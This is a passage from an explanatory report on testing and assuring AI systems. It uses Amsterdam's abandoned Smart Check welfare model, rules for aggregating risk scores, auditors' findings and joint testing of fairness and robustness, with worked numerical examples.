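Amsterdam's Smart Check, which helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate, closely resembles the benefits model in the running example. Dutch authorities had earlier harmed innocent people by using biased algorithms to fight benefit fraud. The city wanted to avoid repeating this and tried to build a fair model openly, according to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*.

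The documented preparation was thorough. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentary on the project, describes the model as an explainable boosting machine that used 15 non-sensitive criteria. This type of model learns a separate curve for each feature and mostly adds up the results, so an official can see how much each feature contributed to a score without a separate attribution method.

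Testing before the pilot still found that the first version unfairly targeted migrants and men, even though its features did not include sensitive ones. An official could have read every curve without finding this bias, because it only appears when testers compare results between groups. Ordinary features can carry information about nationality or sex, as the paper form does about group B.

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, which makes some past cases count more than others. The benefits example illustrates a common version of the method. Developers choose weights that move the base rates of 10% in group A and 20% in group B to the overall 12%:

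| | Weight of an incorrect claim | Weight of a correct claim |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.12 / 0.10 = 1.20 | 0.88 / 0.90 = 0.98 |
| Group B | 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.88 / 0.80 = 1.10 |

A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to link group B's characteristics with incorrect claims. If officials had wrongly recorded too many errors in group B, this might bring the model's predictions closer to the truth. If the recorded difference was real, the model will miss more incorrect claims in that group. The weights correct only for the groups that developers choose and don't directly control how the model treats others.

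The city then tried the revised model on live applications. According to a summary of the joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw, hosted by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The Digital Speaker says the bias reversed, and the model now unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women. MIT Technology Review reported that the city concluded the system was neither fair nor effective. The city scrapped the model, and the register gives September 2023 as the end date.

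The reversal may have happened because the correction was too strong, like the threshold change at the second hospital, or because the live applicants differed from those in the old records. Chance may also have played a part, because a pilot produces far fewer results than years of past investigations. Scoring the same live applications with both the original and the reweighted model could help narrow down the cause. Any difference between the scores would come from the revision, while a bias present in both would point to the applicants or the labels. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants, so outsiders could attempt at least part of this comparison.

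Amsterdam's decision was simpler because its model was ineffective, which left the city no benefit to weigh against the bias. Even a fair model would have wasted officials' time if it didn't work. If the model had worked but was still biased, the city would have had to decide how much unfairness to accept. British police, by contrast, believed that the lower threshold helped them catch suspects, and they kept it.

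### Which tests revealed the problems

| Case | Main mechanism | Test that missed the problem | Test that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | Shared cause: the sources of the images | Performance on new images from the same sources | Performance at other hospitals, then saliency maps and marker swaps |
| Fairness across hospitals | Dependent test: the bias verdict assumed similar conditions elsewhere | Bias test at the first hospital | Bias test at other hospitals |
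| Police face search | Side effect of a fix: a higher threshold cut bias and potential matches | Ranking test without a threshold | False positive rates by group at several thresholds |
| Smart Check | Side effect of a fix: bias moved to other groups after reweighting | Reading the model's features | Comparison of groups before and during the live pilot |

More than one mechanism can operate in the same case. In the police case, false matches at low thresholds and missed matches at high ones had a shared cause, because the old software didn't separate similar faces well enough. Moving the threshold reduced one error but increased the other, while a better algorithm reduced both in the laboratory. Smart Check also involved a dependent test, since the bias result from past applications was useful only if the pilot's applicants were similar to the past ones.

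The tests that revealed problems all used existing techniques. Testers ran an ordinary accuracy or bias test on people from another place or period, or split an existing result by group and threshold. Separate teams can easily miss these combined tests, because the bias team may have no outside data and the robustness team may have no record of which group each person belongs to. Explanations helped in only one case, after another test had already pointed to a problem. This may partly reflect the choice of cases, since two of the four involved little or no testing of explanations.

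### How common such failures are

These four cases can't show how often such failures occur, because researchers and reporters chose cases where something had gone wrong or seemed likely to. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 691 medical devices with AI by late 2023, and a few well-documented problems are little evidence about the rest. DeGrave and colleagues also tested their own copies of a common method, so their result is evidence against the method but doesn't measure each published model.

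Cases where separate tests worked get less coverage than failures. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by in real time, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a post about its audits, covers the pause in two sentences. A developer who finds a shortcut before release and repairs the data may never mention it publicly. Failures can also go unreported if a supplier keeps a bad result confidential or nobody runs the test that would reveal the problem. The published cases could therefore make such failures look either more or less common than they are.

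A better estimate would need a list of systems drawn up before anyone knew the results. If auditors picked 50 at random, applied the same combined tests to each and found a hidden failure in five, the estimated rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Even that rough figure would be more informative than another dozen case studies. Public registers like the Dutch one could supply part of the list, because they include systems no longer in use.

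## How assurance bodies combine the separate results

Auditors who ran combined tests on 50 systems would still have to turn each system's results into one verdict. Every assessment with separate tracks ends with this step. An aggregation rule is the method an assessor uses to combine the results, and the choice of rule can decide whether a system passes.

### Numerical rules

Researchers who compared twelve risk assessment frameworks found no generally accepted rule for combining different risks. They used an OECD database to find countries with at least five laws or policies on new technologies, searched the websites of the EU's institutions and added frameworks from earlier reviews. They left out academic proposals and company documents. They also left out frameworks that gave no direction on combining risks, so such guidance is probably rarer than the sample suggests.

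Even so, only four of the twelve frameworks had a definite rule for combining results. The German Data Ethics Commission's "criticality pyramid" and a human rights framework from the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, both take the highest risk level of any property. The VCIO model, a scoring scheme for trustworthiness, takes an average. The fourth, a questionnaire, adds some scores and subtracts others.

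Suppose an assessor scores the benefits model's risks from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and gives it 1 for accuracy, 4 for bias, 1 for robustness and 2 for explainability. If the department accepts an overall risk of up to 3, the model fails under the maximum rule, which counts only the highest score (4), but passes under the average (2). Averaging lets the good results on the other three properties make up for the burden on group B.

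The two rules can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether a repair helped. Suppose developers reduce the bias risk from 4 to 3, but the repair makes the model easier to mislead and the robustness risk rises from 1 to 3. The maximum falls from 4 to 3, so the model now passes, but the average rises from 2 to 2.25. An assessor who looked only at the maximum would miss the increase in robustness risk.

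Subtracting points creates a different problem, because an unrelated precaution can offset a risk. The four original scores add up to 8. If the limit were 7 and the department got two points off for training its staff, the model would pass with a score of 6 but still wrongly flag as many people in group B as before.

An average also depends on numbers that are often only labels for verbal ratings. In the questionnaire, "little to no impact" on people's rights scores 1 point and "moderate" scores 2, but a moderate impact may be much more than twice as bad. If each level on the five-point scale meant four times as much harm as the level below, the benefits model's scores would become 1, 64, 1 and 4, with an average of 17.5. The limit, which was the third level, would become 16, so the model would fail under the average too. Renumbering the levels in the same order doesn't change the verdict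 under the maximum rule.

None of the four frameworks weights the properties by context. The questionnaire gives points for a system's setting, but these don't change how much bias counts compared with explainability. The benefits model would score 3.2 and fail if bias counted for 70% and each other property for 10%, but it would score 2.4 and pass if bias counted for 40% and the others for 20% each. The department should therefore set its weights before anyone sees the results. The comparison recommends that experts in each field set weights for particular uses, and that assessors justify any departure from them. It also recommends putting one aggregation rule into the planned European standard on conformity assessment and applying it across the other standards, since groups that work independently can't produce an overall assessment.

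Weights matter just as much when a buyer compares models. Steinle objects that leaderboards that average across properties don't reflect what the user needs. Steinle instead proposes preference sampling, in which a program draws many random sets of weights, finds the best model under each set and counts how often each model wins. A user who cares most about robustness can make the program more likely to draw sets that give it a high weight. On the DecodingTrust scores, GPT-4 came first under one set that weighted robustness heavily, while Llama 2 came first under equal weights.

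The ranking of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared earlier on the same benchmark, also depends on the weights. With equal weights, GPT-3.5 leads 72.5 to 69.2. If half the weight goes to robustness to unfamiliar inputs and the rest is shared equally, GPT-4 leads 77.1 to 73.0. Preference sampling makes the choice of weights explicit, but it only ranks the candidates, so the best of eight models could still be unacceptable for screening benefit claims.

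Better weights don't correct for tests that depend on one another. If the benefits model's low bias score came from attributions that later proved unfaithful, the formula would still give a precise total, even though part of it had no evidence behind it. Shared causes also distort the total: if the model relies on the paper form, an average counts that one fault under bias, robustness and explainability.

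### Judging conflicts case by case

Fixed rules are easy to apply consistently, but they treat an unavoidable risk the same as a careless one. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, relies on written argument instead. It divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, including fairness, transparency and reliability. The assessor first rates the damage that a failure in each dimension could do as low, medium or high. Dimensions rated low need no further examination. Reliability can never be rated low, because if unreliable answers could do little damage, a program that gave random answers could replace the system.

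In each remaining dimension, the assessor sets criteria for the particular application, examines the evidence and classes the remaining risk as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. A cross-dimensional step then produces the overall verdict:

- If any of these dimensions has an unacceptable risk, the system fails.
- If all the remaining risks are negligible, the system passes.
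- If some risks are acceptable but not negligible, the assessor asks whether a conflict between dimensions makes them unavoidable. Without a plausible case for this, the system fails. With one, the assessor may pass it, but must explain which dimension took priority and why.

Two risks of the same size can therefore lead to different verdicts. For example, the department can defend the whole 6.9-point gap between the groups' false positive rates only if its labels are right. In the earlier case where officials missed 400 incorrect claims in group A, unequal base rates accounted for only 3.7 points.

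The catalogue's example is a system that assesses creditworthiness. More information about each applicant usually makes predictions more accurate, but data protection and fairness are reasons to use less. The most accurate model may also be one that experts can't interpret. Poretschkin and colleagues think a lender might accept lower performance to get an interpretable model in such a sensitive setting, but they don't specify how much lower. They want someone with authority in the organisation to confirm the decision and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

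This approach depends heavily on the assessor, so two competent assessors can reach different verdicts on the same system. A supplier might argue that it tried three fairer models and all were less accurate. One assessor could find that plausible, while another might want to see 30 attempts or better data. Poretschkin and colleagues still avoid universal limits because a limit that suits one application could be too strict or too lenient for another.

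The cross-dimensional step also requires a justification but no new test, so the assessor can weigh only the conflicts that someone has already found. If a repair made the system worse on a dimension with a low rating, the assessment might contain no evidence of it. Accuracy and robustness both come under reliability, so the assessor has to deal with conflicts between them before the cross-dimensional step.

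The comparison of twelve frameworks treats the catalogue as a possible starting point for more detailed standards. The two works share authors, so this isn't an independent endorsement.

### What auditors and testers report

Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes from TÜV AUSTRIA's audits of several AI systems already in production. In some of them, a good result in one test led a team to neglect another. Developers found systematic faults in unusual cases but ignored them because overall performance seemed good enough. Others trusted an image model too much because an explanation highlighted the centre of the object. Some systems intended for use across Europe had been trained and tested only on data from German-speaking countries. The list is evidence that such mistakes happen in practice, but it gives no frequencies.

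The auditors also describe links between properties. Distribution shift can worsen existing biases or introduce new ones. Explanations can help reveal leakage or a watermark that the model uses as a shortcut. Schweighofer and colleagues doubt that current explanation methods can show that a model uses the right features, so they use these methods to look for faults and don't treat a sensible-looking explanation as a reason to trust the model.

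One of their examples shows how an average can hide complete failure on one group. A model checks metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. If it classifies every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly, it is 80% accurate on a random sample. In a sample with equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy would mean that it got at least 60% of the red parts right. A report on the benefits model likewise needs to state how many claims came from each group.

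TÜV AUSTRIA handles conflicts between performance and fairness by setting minimum requirements for both. For example, a department might require at least 70% recall and a false positive rate of at most 10% in each group.

| Threshold for group B | Recall | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75% | 12.5% | Fails on false positives |
| Raised enough to remove 40 wrong flags and 20 right ones | 70% | 10% | Passes |
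| Raised enough to remove 100 wrong flags and 50 right ones | 63% | 6.3% | Fails on recall |

A team that checked one requirement at a time could move from the first row to the last and report success. If it set both limits together, it would choose the middle row. MISSION KI similarly requires a system to reach its target in every dimension.

The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation describes how 17 organisations that used generative AI worked with 16 specialist testing firms. The testers examined whole applications, almost all of which were already in use. The report lists inaccuracy, including poor robustness, as a risk for 15 applications, unfair bias for five, and inadequate transparency towards users for one.

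Most participants chose measures for one risk at a time. The bank Standard Chartered tested an application that drafts emails to clients. Testers measured accuracy by how often a draft contained invented or contradictory statements, and robustness by how similar the drafts were for the same input. For MIND Interview's recruitment tool, testers compared outcomes by sex, by race and by both together. The combined comparison can reveal, for example, a disadvantage for women of one race that does not show up in the averages for all women and for everyone of that race.

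Two cases came closer to testing interactions. At Changi Airport, testers looked for both toxic answers and refusals of reasonable questions. A stricter filter could reduce toxic answers but increase refusals, so measuring both would reveal the side effect. At Changi General Hospital, an application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for patients. The testing firm Softserve compared the final output with an expert's answer, then checked the facts the model had extracted and worked out which recommendation followed from them under the medical guideline. These checks could show whether a bad recommendation came from misread facts or from a later step.

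The pilot is good evidence of how testers work. Its four main lessons are about choosing relevant risks, creating test data, looking inside the application and using language models as judges. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot can't show how often one property affected another.

OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes the pilot's successor, which opened in July 2025. Each test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. The Sandbox's list of risks includes hallucination, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, but not bias or explainability. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* describes one case in which testers examined a customer service chatbot for those three risks and for undesirable content. That list covers several kinds of test but does not show whether fixing a problem found in one changed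 the result of another.

Any rule for combining results needs those results to be comparable. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Yifan Jia of the testing firm AIDX asks for standard ways to assess accuracy and safety so that results from different tools can be compared. Without them, two firms may give the same score to quite different risks.

### Testing the properties together

Joint testing combines the ordinary tests from each track. For example, the study of medical models that checked fairness at new hospitals compared patient groups, as a bias test does, while also changing the location, as a robustness test does.

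Suppose the benefits department redesigns its form and nothing else changes except recall in group B, which falls from 75% to 50%, perhaps because people in that group more often leave a new question blank.

| Measure | Old form | Redesigned form |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Recall in group A | 75% | 75% |
| Recall in group B | 75% | 50% |
| Share of all claims flagged | 15% | 14% |
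| Share of group B's claims flagged | 25% | 20% |

The model now finds 200 of group B's 400 incorrect claims, down from 300. The 100 extra misses lower overall accuracy by one percentage point, so the model passes a robustness test that allows a drop of three points. It also passes a test of equal recall if the bias team uses data from the old form. Routine monitoring could easily miss the problem too. The overall flag rate falls from 15% to 14%, which is within normal monthly variation, and the fall in group B's flag rate looks like progress towards demographic parity. The department pays 100 more incorrect claims, and people who made honest mistakes may later have to return the money.

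The department could find the fault in four steps:

1. It chooses the groups, disturbances, measures and limits before testing. Here the groups are A and B, and the disturbances are a smudged form and a redesigned one.
2. It puts the same claims through each version of the form and calculates every measure separately for each group. A cell is one combination, such as group B on the redesigned form.
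3. After each fix, it runs the tests in every track again on the changed system.
4. It records which version of the system each verdict covers and which other findings the verdict depends on.

The third step matters because the obvious repair may cause another failure. Suppose developers retrain the model on redesigned forms and group B's recall returns to 75%, but the new model wrongly flags 150 more people in group A. A team that repeated only the failed test would conclude that the repair had worked, and would miss that group A's false positive rate had risen from 5.6% to 7.6% and that overall accuracy had fallen to 89.5%, which is lower than before the repair.

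With repeated testing, a poor model may eventually pass by luck. If developers submitted ten inadequate versions and each had a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 40%. Schweighofer and colleagues recommend methods that control this risk over a series of updates. In fixed sequence testing, every version can be tested with the full 5% chance of a wrong pass, but the series ends at the first failure.

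A more flexible option, the fallback procedure, divides the 5% error allowance in advance among successive versions of a model. Suppose the first three versions receive 2.5%, 1.5% and 1%. If the first version passes, its share carries over and the second version can use 4%. If the first version fails, its share is lost and the second can use only 1.5%. A version with a smaller share needs stronger evidence to pass. Developers can therefore keep improving a model after a failure without getting unlimited chances.

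For the fourth step, the benefits department might keep a record like this:

| Verdict | What it depends on | When to withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is 91% | Reliable labels and the current threshold | The threshold changes, or a recheck finds many wrong labels |
| Recall is equal in both groups | Equally reliable labels and the old form | The form changes, or officials checked one group less closely |
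| Group membership has little influence | Faithful attributions | The explainability team finds them unfaithful |
| A smudged form lowers accuracy by less than three points | Overall accuracy as the measure | The department starts to rely on recall or on results for each group |

The record would have alerted the department as soon as it changed the form, before anyone had measured the new recall.

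### Objections to joint testing

The most obvious objection to running every track again after each fix is the extra work. In Singapore's pilot, many projects needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours, even though most used only a few hundred test cases.

Much of the expense, however, comes from preparing the tests. AI Verify Foundation reports that 13 of the 17 projects had difficulty finding or creating suitable test data. Once a robustness team has 10,000 claims on redesigned forms, splitting the results by group takes little extra work if someone has recorded group membership. Testers can also save the cases and rerun them automatically. Tests that need people, such as asking officials to use explanations, remain expensive, so the department might repeat them only after changes that could affect the explanations.

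The number of combinations is harder to control. Two groups, two age bands, three ways of submitting a claim and four versions of the form already make 48 combinations. Australia's *Statement 26* suggests combinatorial testing where agencies can't test everything. In a common version of this method, testers choose combinations so that every pair of conditions appears at least once, which takes only twelve combinations here. Those twelve would include group B with the redesigned form, but could miss a fault that affects only older people in group B who submit that form on paper.

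Small samples are a more serious objection, because each cell contains only part of the data. Schweighofer and colleagues give an example in which a model must be more than 90% accurate and gets 94% of the test cases right. At the usual 5% level, this is strong enough evidence that it meets the requirement if there are 200 test cases, but not if there are 100.

Requiring a pass in every cell can also reject good models. If an adequate model had a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it would pass all eight only 43% of the time. The department can reduce this problem by collecting more cases from smaller groups, then weighting the results to calculate overall accuracy. It can also compare the same claims on both forms. Of 40 incorrect claims from group B, a model might find 30 on the old form but only 20 of those 30, and no others, on the new one. If the form had no effect,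 a result this one-sided would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time. If there were only 20 incorrect claims and the model missed five that it had found on the old form, the figure would be about 6%, and the assessor should record that the evidence is insufficient.

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, offers a way to set priorities. Evaluators name some failures that they won't tolerate, and developers must fix and retest any that appear. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, a similar system or human performance. The department could set a firm minimum for recall in group B and use the less important cells only to find problems that need a larger test. This saves effort, but it could miss a failure in a cell that nobody thought important.

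The last objection is that joint testing can blur responsibility. With separate tracks, the bias and robustness teams are each responsible for their own results. If group B's recall falls on a redesigned form, both teams are responsible, so each may wait for the other to act. Merging the teams would create another problem, because the work requires different skills and the law may impose separate duties.

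The department can keep the separate teams and make one official responsible for the combined results. The Fraunhofer catalogue supports this arrangement, since it calls for an authority that accepts the remaining risks. Each team would still run its own tests and sign its own verdict, while the official would decide who investigates a failed cell and which verdicts to suspend during the investigation. For the redesigned form, the official might first ask the people who wrote the new questions to look at the blank answers, because the form had changed while the model had stayed the same.
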